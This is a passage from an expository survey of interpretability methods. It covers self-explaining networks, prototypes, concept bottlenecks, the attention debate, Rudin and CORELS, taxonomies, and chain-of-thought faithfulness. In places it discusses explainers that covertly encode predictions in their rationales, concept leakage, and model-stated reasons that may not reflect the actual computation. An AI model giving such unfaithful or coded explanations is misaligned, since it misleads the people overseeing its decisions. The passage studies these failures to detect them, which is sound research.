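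A person can see exactly which words the encoder received. But *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) points out that the design doesn't show how the encoder uses them. How the generator chooses the words is also hidden, and its choice depends on the whole text. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Jethani and colleagues that explainers trained jointly with a predictor often learn to encode the prediction in the explanation.

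Suppose a generator may pass only one answer from each loan form to the encoder. It could pass the income answer when the applicant should be approved and the debt answer otherwise, and the encoder could approve whenever it receives an income answer. Together they would get all eight verdicts right, even though the encoder ignores whether either answer is yes or no. A's rationale would be her stable income and B's his heavy debt, which both sound sensible. The code would be noticeable only in odd cases, such as an applicant without a stable income who is refused with the rationale "low debt". The beer test doesn't rule out such a code, since a generator could build one from words in the right sentences.

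### Weights that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola started from the linear model, in which each feature has a fixed weight, and let the weights depend on the input. In its basic form, their self-explaining neural network computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is the weight that concept gets for this input. The explanation is the list of concepts and weights. The concepts should be few and meaningful, and similar inputs should get similar weights. Without this last condition the formula would explain very little, because if the weights could vary freely from input to input, the network could produce any output. Training therefore penalises weights that differ from the gradient of the output with respect to the concepts.

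Anyone can check the final multiplication and addition, which the network actually performs. However, the formula allows different explanations of the same decisions. If the concepts are the three answers on the loan form, the weights (2 + 2c, 1, 0), (2, 1, 2a) and (2 + c, 1, a) all reproduce the bank's score. They give A contributions of (4, 1, 0), (2, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 1). The gradient penalty can't pick out one of these explanations, because A's gradient, (4, 1, 2), doesn't add up to her score. Training therefore has to compromise between matching the gradient and matching the score.

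Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty. The explanations were also much more stable than those of LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods. Adding a little noise to a digit barely changed the network's prediction but visibly changed the post hoc explanations. Stability doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, since a method that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable.

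The network that computes the weights remains opaque, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave it most of the model's capacity. When the model learns its own concepts, they have no names, so people have to guess what each one means from the training examples that activate it most. The paper says only that one concept "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes".

### Prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. For bird photographs, a convolutional network first turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and every prototype is the representation of a real patch from a training photograph. If d is the distance from a prototype to the nearest patch of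 the new picture, the similarity score is

log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. A weighted sum of these scores gives the total for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 for its similarity to a prototypical head and the wing 4.392 for its similarity to a prototypical wing.

A viewer can see the matching patches and follow the sum, but cannot tell why the network treats two patches as similar. An ordinary convolutional network converts the patches to lists of numbers, and similarity depends on the distance between those lists, so two heads might match because of their colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a post hoc method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes, so the combination is hard to classify as either intrinsic or post hoc. *This Looks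 Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the network to show several training patches for each prototype, so a viewer might notice that they all share, for example, a shade of blue.

### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes models that make predictions from concepts people choose and name in advance. One network, g, maps an input x, such as an X-ray, to scores for concepts such as "bone spurs". A second model, f, uses only those scores to predict the severity of arthritis, so the output is f(g(x)). The error was comparable to that of standard networks, and a doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the prediction changes. The main drawback, as *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes, is that the training data need labels for every concept.

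If f is simple, a person can follow the step from concepts to prediction, but the step from pixels to concepts remains opaque. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) examined this second step with post hoc methods and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Those methods have faults, so this result alone doesn't prove that the concepts are wrong.

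A more basic problem is leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) examines this problem. Standard training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an alternative, the Minimal CBM, which also predicts each internal representation from its concept, leaving less room for other information.

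A loan model might have a bottleneck of two concepts, "stable income" and "low debt". The debt score runs from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 means heavy debt. Among applicants with heavy debt, g could give 0.1 to those with a short credit history and 0.4 to those with a long one. If f approves applicants who have a stable income and a debt score above 0.3, the model reproduces all eight of the bank's verdicts, although credit history is not one of its concepts. B and an applicant with a long history would both appear as "stable income, heavy debt", yet the model would refuse only B. If a loan officer confirmed the other applicant's heavy debt by setting the score to 0, the model would refuse that applicant too.

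The risk arises when the designers train g and f jointly, because joint training rewards such a code, which makes the verdicts more accurate. If they train f on the true yes/no labels instead, f cannot learn the code.

### The dispute over attention

Many language-processing networks already seemed to contain an explanation in their attention weights. An attention layer gives each word a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ of the network's internal states hₜ. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map meant to show which words mattered.

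Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mainly using LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews from the website IMDb and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the network put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 1 would be fully positive. They constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01.

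Such alternatives exist because different words can have similar states. If two words have identical states, moving weight from one to the other changes the heat map but not the average. Similar states are likely in an LSTM because each word's state also contains information about its neighbours. In a simpler network that processes every word separately, the correlation on the IMDb reviews rose to about 0.65.

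Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the constructed weights, because Jain and Wallace had altered them separately for each text without producing a trained model that would assign them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, though not the only possible one.

They first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts, so those tasks couldn't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained LSTMs to give nearly the same predictions as the originals with attention weights as different as possible. They compared the two sets of weights by feeding each to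 a simple model that processes every word in isolation.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

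The original weights were evidently not arbitrary, since they helped a different model. The adversarial weights were much worse on three of the four tasks, but on anaemia they worked as well as the originals, so that result gives no reason to prefer one heat map to the other. Even the good results show only that the weights pick out informative words, not that the LSTM relied on those words to the degree the weights indicate.

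*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words would use attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. The question is fair, although saliency methods often disagree with one another. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate over attention as unlikely to be resolved soon. Much of the debate depends on what the attention weights are supposed to explain, because they show exactly how the layer averages its states, but those states are not the same as the input words.

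### Rudin's case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail, parole and medical treatment, should rest on interpretable models wherever possible. In Rudin's view, a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be equal to that model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which those are.

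This is a strong argument against surrogates that imitate a whole model, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. For example, the counterfactual "With low debt, B would have got the loan" is entirely true of the loan model but could not replace it. Rudin separately objects to counterfactuals because the lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for the applicant.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that such a surrogate model can use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal record, because these are correlated with race in the data.

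*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. From the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, it typically produced this list for predicting a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
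3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. Predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions. If 1% of answers contain a typing error, and errors are independent, nearly three quarters of questionnaires will contain at least one.

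The comparison with COMPAS is mostly about secrecy. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Random forests and several other algorithms were not significantly more accurate than CORELS on the same data, which is better evidence that complexity brought no benefit. A readable model can still be unfair. Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But anyone can see that the rules depend on age and prior offences, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records.

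Rudin suspects that accurate interpretable models exist in many fields, because when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin therefore considers a rule forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

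### Accuracy and length

Whether a readable model is less accurate depends on the data. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as credit records. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, yet interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. Even on tables, though, a simpler model can be less accurate. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained models to reproduce COMPAS risk scores, their network was 82.0% accurate and a logistic regression 78.5%. Complexity may help more in imitating a company's formula than in predicting what people will do.

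Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound. Adding prototypes lowered the accuracy of one of Chen and colleagues' bird classifiers by 3.5 percentage points but raised another's by 2.9, and even these networks are only partly readable. Interpretable models fall further behind on text. Madsen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that simple interpretable models such as decision trees could not compete with pre-trained language models, and that most companies lacked the expertise to build anything better.

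A model can also become too long to read, so CORELS penalises length by minimising the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. At λ = 0.005, a rule is included only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. On data from police stops in New York, the search produced two rules in 0.6 seconds with a high λ, and six to ten rules in about 27 minutes with a low one.

Rudin answers that a long model's decisions can still have short explanations. A bank might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions and tell each applicant one condition they met. The loan model refuses people who have no stable income, or who have both heavy debt and a short credit history. The second condition fully explains B's refusal. But an applicant who meets both conditions might be told only about income, find a steady job, and be refused again.

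### The case against both schools

Rudin advocates what Madsen and colleagues call the intrinsic paradigm, which holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained. The post hoc paradigm holds that black-box models can be explained too, though it may be difficult. Madsen and colleagues argue that neither paradigm has been fruitful.

Their main complaint about intrinsic designs is that many, such as attention, constrain only part of the model. Another example is the neural module network, which answers a question by assembling a readable program from smaller networks with names like "find" and "filter". Each smaller network is itself a black box, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests. An explanation built into a network can therefore describe one step accurately and still mislead people about the whole, as the leaking debt score does.

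Madsen and colleagues criticise the post hoc school because researchers repeatedly propose methods that others then show to be unfaithful. They concede that a good method may yet appear, but argue that nobody could be sure of recognising it without guarantees.

The criticism of intrinsic designs is weak when applied to a four-line rule list, because the whole model is visible. Madsen and colleagues themselves approve of choosing a model because it is intrinsically explainable, as long as its users also measure faithfulness.

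They describe three other directions. The first is to train a model so that a particular explanation method becomes faithful to it. The second is to have models state their own reasons, as chatbots do, though in their view there was little evidence in 2024 that such reasons were faithful. The third, to which Madsen had contributed, is to build models whose explanations are easy to test. Testing an explanation by deleting the words it marks as important has the same weakness as the blurring test for images, because ordinary models were not trained on such inputs. Training on incomplete texts removes that problem. A program can then search for the explanation that does best on the test, though the result is still a decision explanation.

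## Published taxonomies and where their categories overlap, 2016 to 2026

Most published classifications of explanation methods separate models that people can follow directly from explanations added afterwards, a division that Madsen and colleagues criticise. These classifications combine it with other distinctions and draw on a shared vocabulary. But terms such as "post hoc" and "self-explaining" have different meanings in different schemes, so two surveys can describe how a method works in the same way and still put it in different categories.

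### Transparent, self-explaining and post hoc

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which is about how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from the model. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training behaves, for instance if they can prove that training always settles on the same solution. The loan formula, 2a + b + 2ac with a threshold of 3, is simulatable and decomposable. Nobody can judge its algorithmic transparency without knowing how the bank arrived at the numbers.

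In this scheme no type of model is transparent at every size. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model can also be easier to simulate for one decision than as a whole. A tree with ten yes/no questions on every path has 1,024 endpoints, too many to keep in mind, but following the decision on any one applicant takes only ten steps. People have none of the three forms of transparency, so a loan officer's stated reasons are post hoc even though they come from the person who made the decision.

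Later schemes added the term "self-explaining" and gave it different meanings. Arya and colleagues reserve it for models that generate explanations of single decisions, and they put models that people can read in a separate category. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) uses it for both. The survey classes an explanation as self-explaining if it relies only on what the model computes while making its prediction, and as post hoc if it takes a further operation afterwards. Decision trees and networks with attention are therefore both self-explaining.

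Danilevsky and colleagues sorted 50 papers on language processing by scope and by whether the explanation is produced with the prediction (self-explaining) or afterwards (post hoc). They classed 35 as local and self-explaining, 11 as local and post hoc, 3 as global and post hoc, and 1 as global and self-explaining. Gradients should count as post hoc, because they are calculated in a separate backward pass that the network doesn't need to produce its output. Yet gradient saliency appears among the techniques in both local groups, perhaps because each paper got one main label even if it used several techniques. The figure of 35 counts papers, so it is a poor guide to how many methods are self-explaining. Of those 35 papers, 22 score the importance of features, often with attention weights, whose value as explanations was already in dispute.

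Arya and colleagues classify TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) differently in their taxonomy and their toolkit. The taxonomy lists it as self-explaining, while the software puts it in the class for directly interpretable models. TED trains a model on past cases and the explanations people wrote for them, and the model then returns both a decision and an explanation for each new case. A loan applicant could not tell from either label that the explanation is a prediction of what a loan officer would have written.

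Sheh and Monteath first published their scheme of source, depth and scope in 2018 and posted it again in 2026. They call the source of an explanation introspective if the information comes from the process that produced the decision, and a post hoc rationalisation if it comes from another system or from watching the model's behaviour. Suppose a separate program reads the bank's formula and prints B's sum, 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. The explanation comes from another system, but the information in it comes from the process that refused B, so it fits both definitions. This overlap arises because the dimension combines who explains with how faithful the explanation is. Sheh and Monteath allow for a continuum between the extremes. They would count even a printout of a computer's entire memory at every instruction as introspective, though they consider it useless for anything but trivial problems.

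Schneider asks separately whether the model explains itself, which avoids the problem, but uses "source" for what people can modify to get better explanations: the model, its training objective, its training data or the prompt. Training data matter because language models learn from them how people give reasons. In Schneider's extreme case, a model trained on text without words like "because" would never write an explanation that used them.

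### What is explained, and with what access

A 2018 survey by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues sorts methods by the problem they solve. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) lists the survey's four groups: methods that explain a whole black-box model, methods that explain its outcomes, methods that inspect it, and methods for designing a transparent model instead. These groups overlap. *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of gradients, which explain a single outcome by inspecting the black box.

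Gilpin and colleagues' scheme has three groups. Explanations of processing show why an input led to an output, which they compare to explaining a program's execution trace. Explanations of representation describe the information inside the network, which they compare to explaining a program's data structures. Explanation-producing systems are networks designed to be easier to explain, including some that write a sentence giving reasons for each answer.

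The comparison with an execution trace doesn't fit most processing methods, such as LIME and saliency maps, because they don't recount any steps. A standard image network performs about ten billion operations per picture, so Gilpin and colleagues accept a simpler imitation of the network or a map of the important regions. They concede that such explanations don't represent the underlying decision process. LIME's weights for B are a decision explanation even if a survey lists them under "processing".

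Explanation-producing systems are defined by who explains, so a network of this kind can also explain its processing or its representations. Gilpin and colleagues point out that such networks are hard to test. If an explanation seems unreasonable, the tester can't easily tell whether the network made a bad decision or explained a good one badly.

Neither these schemes nor Arya and colleagues' taxonomy classifies explanations by the access they need. The taxonomy is a decision tree for people who need an explanation. Its questions cover whether the explanation should be static or interactive, whether it is about the data or the model, and whether it concerns one decision or all of them. Further branches separate post hoc methods from models that need no such method, then divide the post hoc methods by form. In the paper's example, the tree leads a loan officer who wants to check an applicant's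 approval to a method that finds similar past applicants, a bank executive to a surrogate for the whole model, and a rejected applicant to a method based on the features of his application.

The toolkit lists Bob's method, the Contrastive Explanations Method, as a white-box explainer. Such explainers generally need access to internals such as the loss function. A consumer group helping Bob could therefore answer every question in the tree correctly and still end up with a method that only the bank can run.

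Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) drew on more than 50 surveys for *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and included access, which they call "portability". They treat "model-agnostic" as a synonym for "black-box" and "model-specific" as a synonym for "white-box". They also consider transparent and self-explaining models always model-specific, because the explanation depends on a special type of model.

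Ronge and colleagues show that these synonyms cause confusion because calling a method independent of the model can mean that it works on every AI system, works without access to the internals, or works without altering the model. Asking a chatbot for its reasons is both model-specific and black-box, so "model-specific" cannot mean "white-box".

The table matches each scheme's terms to the four questions. A dash means that the scheme has no separate category for the question.

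| Scheme | Who explains? | Decision or process? | One decision or all? | What access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | – | Transparency; post hoc explanation | Local explanation, as one type of post hoc explanation | – |
| Guidotti and colleagues | – | – | Outcome explanation; model explanation | – |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Explanation-producing systems | Processing; representation | – | – |
| Arya and colleagues | Self-explaining; directly interpretable; post hoc | – | Local; global | Only in the software: black-box; white-box |
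| Danilevsky and colleagues | Self-explaining; post hoc | – | Local; global | – |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Intrinsic; blended; self-explaining; post hoc | Processing; inner representation; development; and others | Local; global | Model-agnostic; hybrid; model-specific |
| Schneider | Self; other models or algorithms | Taken over from earlier surveys | Input, output and interaction scope | Black-box; grey-box; white-box |
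| Sheh and Monteath | Introspective; post hoc rationalisation | Depth: attribute; model | Justification; teaching | Part of "source" |

Some of these matches are loose. Lipton's "transparency" covers the training algorithm as well as the steps from input to output. Sheh and Monteath's "teaching" covers any explanation that isn't focused on particular decisions, including a list of cases that the model treats as similar. Schneider's "interaction scope" allows an explanation to cover a whole conversation, which is more than one output but much less than all the model's behaviour.

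### Methods that change category from survey to survey

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found only three distinctions that they shared. The first is between models that are explainable from the start and explanations made after training (post hoc). The second is between local and global explanations. The third, which applies only to post hoc methods, is between model-agnostic and model-specific ones. The papers did not share a distinction based on who explains or on whether the explanation concerns the process.

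Speith found four ways of building a taxonomy. The functioning-based approach sorts methods by how they extract information, such as by altering inputs or using a network's structure. The result-based approach sorts them by what they produce, such as feature scores, a surrogate model or examples. The conceptual approach classifies each method along several largely independent dimensions, such as scope and stage. The mixed approach combines elements of the other three in a single diagram.

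The mixed diagrams place "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual explanation" and "local explanation" side by side, which suggests that a method can belong to only one of them. LIME belongs to all four because it fits a simpler model, scores features, can display the scores as highlighted patches of an image, and explains one prediction. Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they cover so many methods, but calls this side-by-side layout "highly misleading".

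Many disagreements between surveys arise because their categories answer different questions. Of the surveys that Speith compared, one classes counterfactuals as local explanations and another as example-based. Both are right, because a counterfactual explains a single decision by giving an example, such as the same loan applicant with less debt. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as stripes, is a "concept model" in one survey and a "meta-explanation" in another, meaning a method that aggregates other explanations. The first label fits because TCAV gives its results in terms of concepts. The second has some basis because a TCAV score summarises the sensitivities for many separate pictures.

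The surveys also have conflicting classifications for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. McDermid and colleagues class integrated gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT as perturbation-based. Samek and Müller place integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the network's structure. Integrated gradients calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs between a baseline and the real input, so it uses both gradients and perturbations, and placing it in only one of those categories is partly wrong.

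Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that lets a method have several labels on one dimension, along with a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. Allowing several labels would work well for LIME and integrated gradients. Adding dimensions, however, can make a taxonomy hard to take in, and Speith notes that Sokol and Flach list more than 30, too many to give anyone an overview.

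### What makes a method global

Søgaard reviewed ten taxonomies and found even less agreement. Six methods appear in more than one survey, and the surveys disagree about how to classify four of them. Most surveys classify LIME as local, for example, but one classifies it as both local and global.

Søgaard also found that "post hoc" has two meanings. For local methods it means "after inference", once the model has produced an output. For global methods it means "after training". For example, a counterfactual for B can exist only once the bank has refused him, whereas TREPAN, the algorithm that imitates a network with a decision tree, could run before anyone applied for a loan. The boundaries of the second meaning are also unclear, and Søgaard asks how to classify a probe that researchers train alongside the model during the last round of training.

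To settle such cases, Søgaard defines a method as global if it fits parameters to a sample by minimising some objective, and as local otherwise. Probes and TCAV are therefore global because they train a classifier on many examples, even though TCAV then calculates a sensitivity for each picture. A second dimension separates methods that send anything, such as gradients, backwards through the network from methods that only run it forwards.

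Under the definition, LIME should be global because it fits the weights of a linear model to a sample of altered copies of an input, but Søgaard lists it as local. A program can calculate Shapley values directly or by fitting a regression, as Kernel SHAP does. The definition makes the first method local and the second global, although the explanations would be identical.

Søgaard could reply that a global method needs a sample that represents the model's usual inputs. The discussion suggests this requirement, though the formal definition doesn't include it. LIME and Kernel SHAP would then be local because they sample variations on one input, while probes and TCAV would remain global.

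But this repair conflicts with another of Søgaard's conclusions, that only global methods can be unfaithful. Søgaard calls a method faithful if its fitted part reproduces its target exactly, with zero loss. A method that fits nothing has no such loss, so it cannot be unfaithful, though people may misinterpret the quantities it reads off. LIME's surrogate gives B 2.08 points when the model gives him 2, so LIME is unfaithful by this definition. Either LIME is global, and the definition of "global" covers an explanation of one decision, or it is local, and a local method can be unfaithful.

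The argument is stronger for methods that actually fit nothing. The gradient for A, (4, 1, 2), exactly measures how fast her score changes with each input. An error arises only if someone misinterprets it to mean that her credit history earned her two points separately from the four for income.

The same defence would apply to a method that gave every applicant the explanation (1, 1, 1). Nothing in it is fitted, so by Søgaard's definition it could not be unfaithful. Gilpin and colleagues take the opposite view, that saliency maps can be tested for faithfulness, because the maps are meant to show what the model is sensitive to. A tester can cover each part of an image in turn, record how much the output changes, and compare the results with the map. A method that always gave (1, 1, 1) would fail such a test on the loan model, since losing a stable income lowers A's score by four points and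 losing low debt lowers it by one.

Zero loss doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the model's process either, since a rule can reproduce every output without following the same steps. Søgaard's claim holds only in that fitting a surrogate adds a source of error, which researchers can estimate by checking the surrogate on new inputs. If a method fits nothing, users have to state what its numbers are supposed to mean before they can test that statement.

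TracIn is also hard to classify. It estimates how much each training example influenced a prediction, using copies of the model saved during training. Søgaard lists TracIn as global but lists influence functions, which estimate the same thing, as local. Elsewhere in the paper, Søgaard states that every method that explains through training examples is necessarily local. TracIn adds up products of gradients and fits no new parameters, so it is also local under the definition. It is harder to decide whether TracIn is post hoc, because it needs the copies saved during training but can explain a prediction made long afterwards.

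### Three meanings of "process"

The surveys also disagree about what a process explanation is. In one sense, the process is the series of steps in a single run. For B, the model added 2, 0 and 0, compared the total with 3, and refused the loan. Gilpin and colleagues use this sense when they mention execution traces.

"Process" can also mean the model's general logic, such as the formula 2a + b + 2ac and its threshold. Danilevsky and colleagues use the word this way when they define a global explanation as one that reveals how the model's predictive process works, independently of any particular input. Schwalbe and Finzel similarly associate local explanations with why the model made a decision and global ones with how it makes decisions. If "process" has this meaning, every process explanation is global, and no category fits the account of B's sum.

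In its third sense, "process" means how people built and governed the system: which past loans the bank used, who chose the threshold, and how often anyone reviews it. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute use the term this way in their guidance, where a process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system, and an outcome-based explanation clarifies a particular decision.

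A bank could give a full explanation in the third sense without telling B anything about his refusal or inspecting the model. The evidence is in documents and records, and Casper and colleagues class access to these as outside-the-box. Explaining the steps or the general logic requires evidence about the computation itself. A regulation that demands "an explanation of the process" could therefore require quite different disclosures depending on which sense its drafters intended.

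Some schemes have a category for part of the third sense. Schwalbe and Finzel's "development" covers what happens during training, and Sheh and Monteath's "model" depth covers how the model arose from its training data and background knowledge. Such explanations can still concern a single decision. In Sheh and Monteath's example, someone asks a service robot why it went the long way around a building, and it answers that Fred told it to go that way the week before. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) makes temporal scope one of its four axes, alongside level of organisation, mode of analysis and scope of generalisation. It uses these axes to map research on topics such as grokking, in which a network suddenly starts doing well on new data long after it has mastered its training data. Grokking is a change over the course of training, so the steps of one run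 would not be enough to explain it.

### The sixteen combinations

Two answers to each of the four questions give sixteen combinations. These leave out intermediate cases such as grey-box access and explanations that cover a group of applicants. In the table below, "process" means the steps of a run or the general logic, but not how people built the system.

Whether a self-explanation is white-box or black-box has to depend on what the model uses to produce it, since the user only reads the result. It counts as white-box if the model draws on its own internals, and as black-box if the model uses only its inputs and outputs, as an outsider would.

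| Source and access | Decision, local | Decision, global | Process, local | Process, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External, black-box | LIME; counterfactuals | TREPAN's tree as a summary of the decisions | Contested: a line of reasoning reconstructed from the result | Contested: TREPAN's tree as the network's own logic |
| External, white-box | Gradients; integrated gradients | TCAV | Layer-wise relevance propagation, if one keeps the hidden layers' scores | Rules extracted unit by unit; probes |
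| Self, white-box | MYCIN on why it ruled out streptococcus | MYCIN on which findings it uses to identify *Pseudomonas* | MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW | MYCIN's printed rules |
| Self, black-box | A chatbot infers from the conversation what decided its answer | A chatbot infers its usual criteria from its past answers | Contested: a chatbot infers the steps it took | Contested: a chatbot infers how it works in general |

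MYCIN already gave every type of explanation in the third row in the 1970s. It also shows that a self-explanation need not be local, although Arya and colleagues place self-explaining models on the local branch of their tree. The second row shows that white-box access does not imply a process explanation.

Establishing a program's process takes more than black-box access, because programs that work in different ways can give the same outputs, as 2a + b + 2ac and 2a(1 + c) + b do. This is the closest that any of the four answers comes to implying another. Someone with only black-box access can still propose a process, and can refute it by finding an output that doesn't fit. If they also know that the program multiplies out every term before adding, they can work out its steps from the eight scores. The contested cells therefore contain hypotheses about the process, and their quality depends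 on assumptions that the outputs alone can't confirm.

Part of the dispute over these cells is only about terminology. Schwalbe and Finzel say that model-agnostic methods usually explain processing, but they count feature attributions and decision boundaries as processing. Under the narrower meaning of the word, both are explanations of decisions, and nobody disputes that black-box methods can supply those. The substantive dispute is over whether such methods can support claims about the steps a model takes.

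Even when two categories are distinct, an explanation in one can sometimes be derived from an explanation in the other. The bank's formula is enough to derive B's sum, both of his counterfactuals and the rule that nobody without a stable income gets a loan, but none of those three explanations is enough to recover the formula. Søgaard suggests summarising local explanations over a representative sample to get a global one, which describes the model's typical behaviour but can miss rare cases.

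Before language models, the fourth row was essentially empty, and Schwalbe and Finzel excluded it by equating self-explaining with white-box. The bank's program could have resubmitted B's form to itself with one answer changed and reported the result, but there was little reason for a program to test itself from outside when it had access to its own rules. The image classifiers that generate "because" sentences came close to fitting this row. In one that Schwalbe and Finzel describe, the part that writes the sentence reads the classifier's intermediate features as well as its prediction, so it still has some access to the internals.

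Language models made it hard to tell the last two rows apart. Suppose a language model refuses B's loan and, when he asks why, answers that low debt would have changed the result. It may have drawn on the computation that led to the refusal, or it may have inferred a likely reason from B's form and its own answer, as any other reader could. B can receive the same sentence in both cases, so it takes an experiment to decide which row the sentence belongs to, such as checking whether another model given the same conversation predicts the first model's behaviour equally well.

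## Language models that state their own reasons, 2022 to 2026

MYCIN's programmers wrote routines that let it explain itself. A language model can give reasons without such routines because it has learned from its training text how people give them. Anyone who can ask it a question can also ask why it gave its answer. This requires only black-box access, even if the model is a network with hundreds of billions of weights that nobody can follow.

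Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a language model, which reads B's form and writes "Refuse". B asks why, and the model replies that his debt is too high. Researchers have developed several tests of whether such a reply reflects what led to the refusal.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. If B asks for a reason after the verdict, the text of that reason cannot have caused the verdict, though the reason may still be true. In the usual design, a model writing its reason can draw on intermediate values that it computed while reading the form, but unlike MYCIN, it has no routine that reliably turns those values into a report. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that reasons given after the verdict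 reflect real introspection, because they hold that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That claim is too strong for the usual design, since the model can still use those intermediate values.

A chain of thought comes before the answer. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the technique in 2022 as a way to get better answers, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains before they reply. The model computes its verdict from text that includes the steps it has written. The form x can therefore influence the verdict y directly (x → y) or through the chain c (x → c → y), so the chain may be part of the process. But the model still has access to the form and may reach a refusal whatever the steps contain.

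In a post about their paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness (whether an explanation accurately describes the reasoning) from causal faithfulness (whether the explanation affected the answer). A reason given after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness. A chain of thought can have either without the other. For example, the model's written steps might correctly describe how B's debt leads it to refuse him, even though the refusal doesn't depend on those steps.

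### Cutting and corrupting the steps

To find out whether an answer depends on the written steps, a tester can change the steps and ask for the answer again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They first let the model write a chain of thought and recorded its answer. Then they altered the chain in four ways:

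- They cut it off after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all.
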